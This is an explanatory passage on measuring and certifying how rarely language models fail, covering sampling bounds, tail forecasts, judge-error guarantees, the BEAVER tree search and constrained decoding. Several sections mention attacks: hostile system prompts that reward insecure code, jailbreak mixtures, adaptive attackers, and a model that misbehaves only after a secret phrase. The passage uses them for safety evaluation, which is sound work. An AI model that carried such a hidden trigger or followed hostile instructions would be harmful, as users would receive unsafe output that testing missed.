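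### Failures too rare to test for

A bound of one in a million requires about three million passes, and engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined flight-control software, which was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing could never show that the software met the requirement. They also rejected the idea of running several separately written versions of the program and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

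Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They pointed out how little a clean record proves to someone who starts with no other evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset, then after $n$ passes the probability of another $n$ passes in a row is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1}$$

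For 300 passes this is 301/601, barely more than an even chance. Any greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a company can run a model on millions of prompts in parallel. A failure-rate bound of one in a million is therefore feasible if a machine does the scoring. But a service that handles ten million requests a day and fails once in a million will still fail about ten times a day. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on average less than once in $N$ requests, a tester needs about $3N$ consecutive passes. For this service, showing an average of less than one failure a day would take about 30 million passes, three times its daily traffic.

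### Forecasting what the sample doesn't contain

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. For each prompt they estimated the probability $p$ of a bad output, which is informative even when tiny, rather than only recording whether one occurred. The highest $p$ among a thousand prompts is usually larger than the highest among a hundred, and how it grows gives a hint about the highest among a million.

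To extend the pattern, the researchers converted each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls in roughly a straight line at high values of $\psi$. The researchers fitted this line to the highest scores in the sample and extended it to estimate the score that only one prompt in a million would exceed. They reported useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

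The result is an estimate. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, but nobody has proved that a given model's failures follow one. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, and no prompt in the sample contains the phrase, the line will not reflect that behavior. Nazeri and colleagues likewise describe this work as empirical estimation without guarantees. Their own method proves a lower limit on the probability of harm, but only for one prompt at a time.

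Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many answers a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. For a new prompt, they seek a lower bound $L$ on the position of the first unsafe answer, and they accept that the bound will be wrong for a chosen share of prompts, say 10%.

It is often impossible to measure directly the wait, meaning the number of attempts until a prompt produces an unsafe answer. If a prompt produces one once in a million attempts and the tester can make only ten, the tester learns only that the wait is longer than ten. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods. A model first predicts the wait from the prompt. The researchers then check its predictions on a separate set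 of prompts and lower them until an acceptably small share are too high. To save effort, they randomly choose which prompts get a long series of answers, and give those series extra weight to make up for the ones they skipped.

Here there is a theorem, and it holds however bad the prediction model is. Bad predictions only make $L$ uselessly low. The prompts must be independent, although the answers to a single prompt need not be, and the length of each series must not depend on the answers in it. The theorem also subtracts a margin from the promised 90%:

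$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts used for checking, $\gamma$ is the largest weight, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, if every series is long enough to check the guess, $\gamma$ is 1 and the margin is 4.6 percentage points, so the proved figure is about 85%. If some prompts have only a one-in-ten chance of a long enough series, $\gamma$ is 10 and the margin grows to 25 points. A company can use this way of measuring risk to find which prompts need stronger checks. It would still need the three million passes, because prompts that fail immediately could all be among the 10% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

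### What a certificate leaves open

The Clopper–Pearson bound is proven only under assumptions that a tester can easily break without noticing. Suppose the insurer's 300 letters come from 30 branch offices, ten from each, and letters from the same office always pass or fail together because they use the same form. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, so if every letter passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, not 1%. Rewording each of 30 prompts ten times can cause the same problem.

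Lumos draws prompts independently, but it can't control the outside tools it calls. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require these tools to keep no memory between runs and to stay unchanged during the test. A judge model that still has the previous case in its context breaks this rule. A provider that updates the tested model partway through also undermines the certificate, because the observations no longer all come from the same model. If engineers fix a model because of the failures they saw, they need new prompts to certify the repaired version.

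The tester also decides what the distribution contains. In the braking program, a model that always replies "no need to stop" would be right half the time if half the scenes had a barrier, and 95% of the time if one scene in twenty did. Both certificates would be correct. Lumos makes this choice easy to inspect because its programs are about half as long as Python scripts for the same tests and keep the probabilities separate from the technical details. But no formula can show that the chosen prompts resemble the ones people will send.

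Attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model reveal a password, an ordinary user will probably never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. LLMCert-B includes jailbreaks in its distributions, which makes the test harder, but it still measures how often a random mixture works. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates describe average behaviour, not the worst case. An attacker can also learn from each refusal and change the next attempt. A Lumos program can copy one such strategy by choosing its next question based on the model's last reply, but it can't cover strategies that nobody has written down.

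### When the judge is wrong

All these bounds depend on what the checker marks as a failure. The checker is a simple text comparison for a yes-or-no question about a simulated road, but for bias or harm it is usually a trained classifier or another language model. The detector in LLMCert-B's gender tests matched human judgments in only 76% of cases.

A bad output either gets flagged by the judge or is one of the judge's mistakes, so

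$$P(\text{bad output}) \le P(\text{judge flags it}) + P(\text{judge is wrong}).$$

Random sampling can make the first term on the right as small as the tester's budget allows. But if the judge misjudges 10% of outputs, the true failure rate could still be 10% even if three million outputs all pass. In practice, many of the judge's mistakes may be false alarms, but the tester can't tell how many from the pass count.

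We can also bound the judge's error rate. The simplest way is to have people label a random sample of outputs, count how often the judge disagrees with them, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula. This requires labelled examples that were not used to train the judge, and labels are expensive. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) instead uses the same examples for training and for the guarantee.

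Normally this would be cheating, since a judge could memorise its training examples. A PAC-Bayes bound allows it but charges for complexity. The more bits it takes to write down what training changed in the judge, the more room there was for memorising, and the larger the penalty. A simplified and slightly looser form of their bound is

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{2n}}$$

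where $R$ is the judge's true error rate, $\hat R$ its error rate on the $n$ labelled examples, $b$ the number of bits including a small overhead, and $1-\beta$ the confidence.

The bound is useful only if $b$ is small. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original model alone, produced changes of 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled prompts and responses. The resulting bound was 100%, which gives no information. Lamb and colleagues trained far fewer numbers and rounded them coarsely. In the most extreme case, the whole change to a judge with 8 billion parameters fits into 80 bits. By the formula above, this adds about 1 percentage point to the bound on the error rate with 300,567 examples, and about 21 points with 792, the size of their smallest collection.

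With this method, the certified error rates of five judges on BeaverTails were between 16.9% and 22.6%. Compression added 2.1 to 6.7 points to the judges' measured error compared with ordinary LoRA. The method provides a guarantee without setting any labelled data aside, but the certified error rates are too high to show that failures are rare. If a harness used such a judge on the same kind of data, the failure rate could still be about 17% or more even with a perfect score.

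The guarantee also applies to only one setting. Lamb and colleagues assume a fixed generator, meaning that the judged model, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts all stay the same. If any of these changes, the old certificate no longer applies, even if the judge works as well as before. A harness that compares two models with the same judge therefore needs a certificate for each, and a new release needs another. If the judge is unchanged, the recalculation takes only one pass over a sample from the new setting. But people have to label that sample first, and companies use judge models in large part to avoid such labelling.

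## Bounding every possible answer to one prompt: BEAVER

A Lumos certificate covers many prompts but usually only one answer to each. A tester may also want to know how often a model would fail if it answered the same prompt many times. Sampling can estimate this failure rate, with a Clopper–Pearson interval around the estimate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's token probabilities to calculate limits on the failure rate for one prompt. These limits are formally guaranteed, like the earlier range of 1% to 3% for a single letter.

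### The tree of possible answers

All the answers a model could give to a prompt form a tree. At the root, the model has written nothing. Each branch adds one token, and a path ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a path $s$ is the product of the probabilities along it:

$$\mu(s) = \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid \text{prompt}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

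If the model starts with "3 March" with probability 0.30 and then writes "1987" with probability 2/3, it reaches "3 March 1987" with probability 0.20. The probabilities of the branches leaving any point add up to 1, so all the answers beyond that point have the same total probability as the point itself. A program can therefore account for a whole region of the tree without exploring it.

A language model has too many possible outputs to explore them all. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion two-token sequences and more than 10⁸² sixteen-token sequences. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier tool that trims the tree of possible outputs. (PCTL is a logic for statements about probabilities.) In one test, the tool kept only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping once they covered 80%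 of the probability or there were 15 of them. Five-token continuations of "The player won because" still produced about 260,000 states for Mistral-7B, and the computation took more than 13 hours. The result was exact only for the trimmed tree.

### How BEAVER narrows the interval

BEAVER also explores only part of the tree, but it keeps track of the probability of everything it has left out. It works as follows:

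1. It starts at the root, with all the probability unresolved.
2. It picks the most probable unresolved path.
3. If the path is a finished answer, the checker passes or fails it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once (a "forward pass") to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds the new branches.
4. It repeats this until no unresolved path has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget of forward passes.

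At any moment, the probability $P$ that an answer passes lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_{s\ \text{passed}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \sum_{s\ \text{passed}} \mu(s) + \sum_{s\ \text{unresolved}} \mu(s)$$

The lower bound counts only answers known to pass. The upper bound also counts everything unresolved, as if all of it would pass.

Suppose the insurer requires a pass probability of at least 0.9 on a letter dated 3 March 1987, whose year is smudged. The checker accepts either way of writing the date and fails an answer as soon as it contains the wrong year. After a few steps, the tree might look like this:

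| Answer so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1987-03-03 (finished) | 0.60 | passes |
| 1981… | 0.05 | fails |
| 3 March… | 0.30 | unresolved |
| anything else | 0.05 | unresolved |

The passing answers found so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the unresolved ones 0.35, so the interval is [0.60, 0.95]. The required 0.9 lies inside it, so the prompt is still "open". BEAVER next expands "3 March", the most probable unresolved path. The continuation "1987" adds 0.20 to the passes and "1981" adds 0.10 to the failures. Passing answers now total 0.80, failing ones 0.15 and unresolved ones 0.05, so the interval narrows to [0.80, 0.85]. Even if every remaining answer were right, the model would fall short of 0.9, so BEAVER certifies the prompt as "risky". It would have certified the prompt as "safe" if the lower bound had risen above 0.9.

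The interval can be wide even when the tolerance is small. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a command that shows all files, including hidden ones, and the checker fails any reply that contains `rm`, `chmod` or the path of the system's password file. After eight forward passes, no unresolved path has a probability above the tolerance of 0.08, but their combined probability is 0.33. The interval is [0.58, 0.91], so the prompt remains undecided. If BEAVER instead fails a path as soon as a forbidden command appears, since nothing written later can remove it, the upper bound falls to 0.83 with three fewer forward passes, and the prompt is certifiably risky.

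The same example has a specification gap, because the checker tests only whether a command contains forbidden text. Of the 0.58 that passes, 0.18 belongs to plain `ls`, which leaves out hidden files, and 0.10 to `echo ~`, which lists no files.

### Why the bounds hold, and what the search guarantees

At each step, every possible answer has passed, has failed, or still lies beyond an unresolved path. When BEAVER expands a path, the new branches have the same total probability as the old path, so neither bound moves. A finished answer raises the lower bound if it passes the check and lowers the upper bound if it fails. The interval therefore always contains the true value and never gets wider. A tester can stop whenever the result is good enough, which the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't allow. The proof assumes the model eventually stops writing, which a length limit ensures.

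To save time, BEAVER follows at most 500 tokens at each step and ignores the least likely tokens, which together make up 1% of the probability. It adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds sound but widens the interval by about 0.02 on average in the longer tests.

Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that always expanding the most probable path reaches a given tolerance $\epsilon$ in the fewest forward passes. Any method that explores the tree from the root, one path per forward pass, has to expand every unfinished path with a probability above $\epsilon$. A path never becomes more probable as it grows, so BEAVER's rule expands only these paths. There are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them at each length. With a tolerance of 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes. The experimental averages reported in the tables for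 these settings range from about 450 to 1,140.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval or the earliest verdict. An alternative rule, which prioritises parts of the tree where answers have already failed, left 122 of 300 coding prompts without a verdict for one model, compared with 143 for BEAVER's rule. The alternative needed 30% more forward passes.

The proof also assumes that the computed probabilities are exact. But they vary slightly from run to run, and two identical runs on the same model disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. When a result is very close to the required probability, the verdict could depend on rounding, so the numerical software is part of the trusted base.

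### Five models under adversarial instructions

The November 2026 version of the paper tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five people's names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a collapsed energy company, and then gives a sixth name. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses. Answers can have up to 16 tokens.
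- **Secure code.** The prompt is a piece of C or C++ code that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A continuation of up to 32 tokens fails if it matches one of a set of patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model continues a provocative sentence for up to 32 tokens. The answer fails if Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives any part of it from the beginning onwards a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

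Every prompt also comes with a system prompt meant to provoke a failure. One of these tells the model that it is writing vulnerable code for a security-testing tool and that safe code counts as an error. The results therefore measure how models behave under hostile instructions, and ordinary users would see fewer failures. Such instructions are a realistic concern for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can write its system prompt.

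The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe or left open. The required pass probability was 0.9 throughout.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
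| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models differ most on toxicity. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, did best on toxicity but about as badly as most of the others on secure code, where BEAVER left between 40% and 54% of the prompts unresolved.

A model judged "safe" may still fail almost one time in ten. Requiring a pass probability of 0.999 would be a stronger guarantee, but most of the intervals are too wide to establish it. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the average width was 0.25 at a tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 took about five times as many forward passes and still left an average width of 0.15.

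The verdicts also depend on the checker, which may be a judge model that makes errors. The privacy checker can't distinguish a memorized address from one inferred from the pattern in the other five. The toxicity verdicts depend on the cutoff too. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

### Is certainty worth the effort?

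Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a "sampling verifier" that draws complete answers at random. The sampler adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers that pass and of those that fail, so its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's. On toxicity, it certified 34 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while BEAVER certified 279. The sampler also used more forward passes, averaging 2,328 per prompt compared with BEAVER's 511. The difference was much smaller on secure code, where BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts across the five models. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampler used 13 times as many passes.

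The sampler must generate a complete answer each time, and a repeated answer adds no information. A toxic answer can also continue in countless ways, each with a tiny probability. BEAVER stops extending an answer at the first toxic word and counts every possible continuation as a failure, while the sampler counts only the one answer it drew. A sampler that also counted every continuation would presumably do better, so the toxicity result partly reflects a weak baseline.

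The comparison also leaves out how testers ordinarily use sampling, which is by accepting a small chance of error. Twenty answers of 32 tokens take at most 640 forward passes. If ten of them are toxic, the prompt is almost certainly risky, because a model that fails at most 10% of the time would produce ten or more failures in twenty answers only about seven times in a million. Certainty adds little for a prompt that fails often. BEAVER is more useful when the model has only a few likely answers. On the privacy task it needed about 19 forward passes per prompt, and the average interval for every model was at most 0.043 wide, which is more precise than twenty samples could be.

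### Searching only for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. This total can never exceed the true probability of harm, however little of the tree they have searched.

To find harmful answers quickly, the method first collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing each answer), averages them for each group, and uses the difference between the averages as a "harmful" direction. The search then prioritizes paths that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still true.

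BEAVER found harmful answers that sampling missed. In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer after starting with an unlikely token, "IAA". Ordinary sampling, also limited to 1,000 generated tokens, found no harmful answers. Developers can use the harmful answers BEAVER finds to retrain the model.

The bounds are often poor measurements, though. Llama 3.1 8B used a banned word such as "gun" or "tunnel" in 8.6% of sampled answers to a request for ways to rob a bank, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.4% to 20.7%. The proven lower bound was about 4 in a billion. Answers in these experiments could be up to 128 tokens long, and the search had covered only a tiny part of the tree.

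A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe, because a low value may mean only that the search missed the harmful answers. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the lower-bound method on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On toxicity, it certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, where BEAVER certified 47, and 6 for Qwen3-4B, where BEAVER certified 8. The test used the 0.9 requirement, which doesn't favour a method designed for very rare harm.

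### From one prompt to a population of prompts

A tester can combine BEAVER with random sampling of prompts. The 300 prompts in each task are independent draws from a larger population. For secure code, that population is the 4,096 combinations of 32 pieces of code and 128 system prompts. BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 45.9% to 57.4%. With 95% confidence, at least 45.9% of the prompts in this population make the model write flagged code more than 10% of the time. For toxicity, the corresponding lower bound is 89.5%.

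Only the lower end of the interval limits the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER left another 120 of the coding prompts undecided, and any of them could be risky too. The result applies only to these 32 pieces of code, each of which appears about nine times in the sample.

This kind of certificate provides information that a test with one answer per prompt can't. Suppose one model always fails on half the prompts, and another fails half the time on every prompt. Both would fail about 150 of 300 single-answer tests, but a developer can use BEAVER's per-prompt bounds to tell them apart. The developer could block the group of bad prompts for the first model but would have to retrain the second.

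### Do answers follow the written reasoning?

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes read the chain to judge whether the answer will be safe. A tester can use BEAVER to check how well this works by drawing a chain at random, keeping it fixed and bounding the possible answers that follow. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, using 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task.

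On toxicity, the answers mostly followed the reasoning. When the reasoning chain contained a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On secure code, the answers followed the reasoning less often. When the draft code in the chain passed the checker, the answer was still risky in 11 of 49 cases for the DeepSeek model and 80 of 164 for the Qwen model.

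In the coding cases that the researchers inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then supplied. These results therefore don't show that the models changed their approach between the draft and the answer. Someone who read the reasoning would still have missed the risk, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models concealed anything. With only ten prompts per task, the percentages could also be quite different with another set of prompts.

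### Access, settings and time

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities. Developers can use it on their own models and anyone can use it on open-weight ones, but outside testers can't use it on models offered only as an online service.

The main results apply to temperature 1. A tester can verify another setting directly, and lower temperatures leave fewer likely answers to check. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the number of open prompts fell from 144 at temperature 1 to 54 at temperature 0.5. When the model always took the most probable token, each prompt had only one answer to check, so none stayed open, and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85.

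A result at the lowest setting can hide failures that appear at higher ones. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small model that plans manufacturing steps and had scored 100% on its test set. They analysed its possible outputs to measure the probability of rule-breaking plans that appear only when the model samples its tokens.

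BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the coding and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on privacy. By checking 32 prompts at once, it finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one high-end GPU (two GPUs for the largest model). On toxicity, almost three quarters of the time was spent running the classifier, which has to evaluate every point in the tree. Using a large judge model instead would make the search far slower.

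### Why longer answers make the tree unmanageable

Thirty-two tokens are only about two dozen English words. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain how fast the tree grows beyond that. They measure a model's "branching factor" $B$, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For answers of $N$ tokens, the effective number of different answers is

$$B^N.$$

Training a model to be a helpful assistant lowers the branching factor $B$ considerably, in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If $B$ stayed at 1.2, there would effectively be about 340 answers of 32 tokens and about 10³⁹ of 500 tokens. $B$ usually falls as the text continues, but even an average of 1.05 gives about 40 billion answers of 500 tokens.

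If the probability is spread evenly over 40 billion answers, each has a probability far below any practical tolerance. BEAVER would stop before finishing any of them, and the interval would stay close to [0, 1] unless many paths failed early. With a tolerance low enough to reach finished answers, BEAVER would need billions of forward passes.

This affects safe answers most. BEAVER can reject a whole branch as soon as a toxic word appears, but it can pass an answer only once the answer is complete. The effect appears even at 32 tokens in the reasoning experiment, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, most of them too improbable for BEAVER to follow to the end. Of the 301 chains in which the Qwen model decided to refuse, BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one.

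## Guaranteeing the format of an output: constrained decoding

BEAVER's search doesn't work for long answers, but if a requirement concerns only the format of an answer, software can stop the model from writing anything that violates it. This technique is called constrained decoding, and it is how the insurer can guarantee that every answer is a calendar date. AI companies offer it as "structured outputs", mainly to developers whose programs read a model's answers with no person in between.

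### From schema to mask

Developers usually describe the format with a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for data, and a schema lists the fields an object must have and what each may contain. The insurer's schema asks for a single field, a date:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" } },
  "required": ["date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
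}
```

A program called a grammar engine compiles the schema into a state machine. Each state represents a point in the output, such as "inside the date, after two digits of the year", and lists the characters that may come next. The engine allows a token if the machine accepts each of its characters in turn.

At each step the engine gives every forbidden token probability zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If $p(t \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ after the text $s$, and $A(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

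$$q(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the letter is dated 3 March 1987. With invented probabilities, and leaving out unlikely tokens, the process might look like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.60, `{"` 0.36, `{` 0.04 | `{"` 0.90, `{` 0.10 |
| `{"` | `letter` 0.50, `date` 0.50 | `date` 1 |
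| `{"date` | `":"` 0.90, `_written` 0.10 | `":"` 1 |
| `{"date":"` | `1987` 0.60, `March` 0.25, `3` 0.15 | `1987` 0.80, `3` 0.20 |
| `{"date":"1987` | `-03-03` 0.97, `/03/03` 0.03 | `-03-03` 1 |
| `{"date":"1987-03-03` | `"}` 0.70, `(` 0.30 | `"}` 1 |

After the closing bracket, the engine allows only the end token. Where the schema leaves no choice, as with the field name, some engines write the text without running the model. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) timed one such engine, Guidance, at about 6 milliseconds per token on simple schemas, compared with 15 for the same model without constraints.

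A machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a compiler that instead produces a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. OpenAI had also trained the GPT-4o version of the time to follow complicated schemas. In the company's tests, the model followed them 93% of the time without masking and 100% with it.

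### The guarantee and its exceptions

If generation runs until the end token, the output fits the grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof by induction. The empty text can be extended to a valid output, each token the engine allows leaves a text that can still be extended to one, and the engine allows the end token only when the text is already valid. This formal guarantee holds for every prompt, model and temperature, even if the model's weights are random.

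The guarantee covers only completed outputs, and only the rules that the engine enforces. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for Claude models, lists three ways in which a response can still break the schema:

- The model may refuse a request for safety reasons. The refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the server still reports the request as successful.
- The response may reach its token limit and stop in the middle of an object.
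- Where a schema gives a list of permitted values, the model may change their capitalisation. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the output may have "Conversation Topic 3".

The response includes a label if the model refused or the output was cut off, but not if capitalization changed. A harness that relies on structured outputs should therefore check the label and run an ordinary schema validator on every response.

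Providers also support different parts of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic's service returns an error for schemas with numerical limits, length limits on text, or definitions that refer to themselves. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* allows numerical limits and self-reference but requires every field to be present. If the insurer wanted to cap a claim amount at 10,000, OpenAI's engine could enforce the cap, while a developer using Anthropic's service would have to check the number afterwards. The developer would at least know from the error that the cap wasn't being enforced.

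### How well engines enforce real schemas

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, web services and configuration files, and tested six engines on most of them. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted ("declared coverage") and for how many it then produced a valid output ("empirical coverage"). The second number divided by the first is the compliance rate. These are the results for 1,976 medium-sized schemas from GitHub:

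| Engine | Accepted the schema | Produced a valid output | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| Llamacpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

The sixth engine, Google's Gemini, accepted under 1% of these schemas. The two commercial services rejected most schemas but usually complied with those they accepted, while the open engines accepted far more and failed more often.

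Runs longer than 40 seconds counted as failures, so a compliance rate of 66% doesn't mean that the other 34% of outputs were complete but invalid. Timeouts account for most of Outlines' low score. The open engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and produced one output per schema. The figures are from January 2025, and the tools have changed since.

A second test measured correctness more directly. The maintainers of JSON Schema publish a suite of small schemas in 45 categories, each with examples of valid and invalid data. An engine should be able to produce every valid example and block every invalid one. XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. An engine that lets invalid data through is unsound, because its users rely on a rule that it doesn't enforce. Blocking valid data is the opposite error, and it can make the right answer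 impossible to produce. Llamacpp did this in 18 categories and Guidance in 7. Passing such a suite wouldn't prove an engine correct, so the engine belongs to the trusted base.

### Masking changes the model's choices

In the fourth row of the first table, the model gives the token `3` a probability of 0.15 because it might write "3 March 1987". The engine allows the 3, since a year could begin with 3. At the next step it blocks "March", so the output can only be a date in the 3000s. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which a model about to write "89,000" can't use the comma and writes "890000" instead.

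Suppose a model writes two digits, the first digit is 0 with probability 0.9, and the grammar allows only 00 and 11.

| Output | Model's probability | Allowed? | Share if the model retries until valid | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.09 | yes | 47% | 90% |
| 01 | 0.81 | no | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0.10 | yes | 53% | 10% |

Discarding invalid outputs and trying again preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones, so 00 comes up in 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of cases. With masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, and the model picks 0 nine times out of ten. The engine then forbids the 1 that would most likely have come next, so 90% of the outputs are 00. At temperature zero, masking would always produce 00, although 11 is the more probable valid answer.

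Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this in the language model Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because every output that began with 0 had to become 00000.

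To sample correctly, the engine would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid output. In the two-digit example, this chance is 0.1 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the correct weights are 0.09 and 0.10. Masking in effect treats every chance above zero as 1. Calculating the true chance for a language model is usually infeasible because it depends on all possible continuations.

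Park and colleagues call the goal grammar-aligned decoding and propose an algorithm, ASAp, that approaches it gradually. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and uses this to correct the next attempt. They prove that the results converge on the right distribution, but the first output is no better than with plain masking, so the method doesn't help a harness that runs each prompt once. Retrying until an output is valid also gives the exact distribution, but it is very slow when valid outputs are rare. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to suit the grammar, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks without slowing down generation.

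Because masking changes the probabilities, a failure rate measured on the unconstrained model doesn't carry over to the constrained one. A tester who wants a Lumos or BEAVER certificate for a product with structured outputs has to run the test with the mask on.

### From syntax to types

A grammar for a programming language can rule out a missing bracket, but such errors are a small part of the problem. In the tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 6% of the compilation errors in AI-written TypeScript were about syntax. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. (A compiler translates or checks a program before it runs, and rejects it if it finds such an error.)

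In one task, CodeLlama 34B had to write a function that tests whether a text contains a whole number. It had converted the text to a number called `num` and had got as far as `parseInt(num`. The model's next choice was `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but a type error because `parseInt` expects text. Mündler and colleagues' engine blocked this continuation. The engine tracks the type of every variable and searches for a series of operations that turns the unfinished expression into the required type. Here it found that `.toString()` turns a number into text, and the model used it and completed the program correctly.

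Across models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, type constraints more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. They raised the share of programs that worked correctly by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a pass rate of 60% would rise to about 62% or 63%. When the models repaired code that didn't compile, the relative gain averaged 37%. A program with correct types can still calculate the wrong thing, so unit tests are still needed to check that it does what was asked. The guarantee also applies only to finished programs in the part of TypeScript that the engine supports.

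### Do constraints make the answers worse?

Several studies have found that models reason less well when they have to produce structured output. *CRANE* (2025) attributes this to grammars that don't allow intermediate steps, and reports that allowing them restores the model's abilities. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately, testing six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Just asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and reformatted its answer in a second pass.

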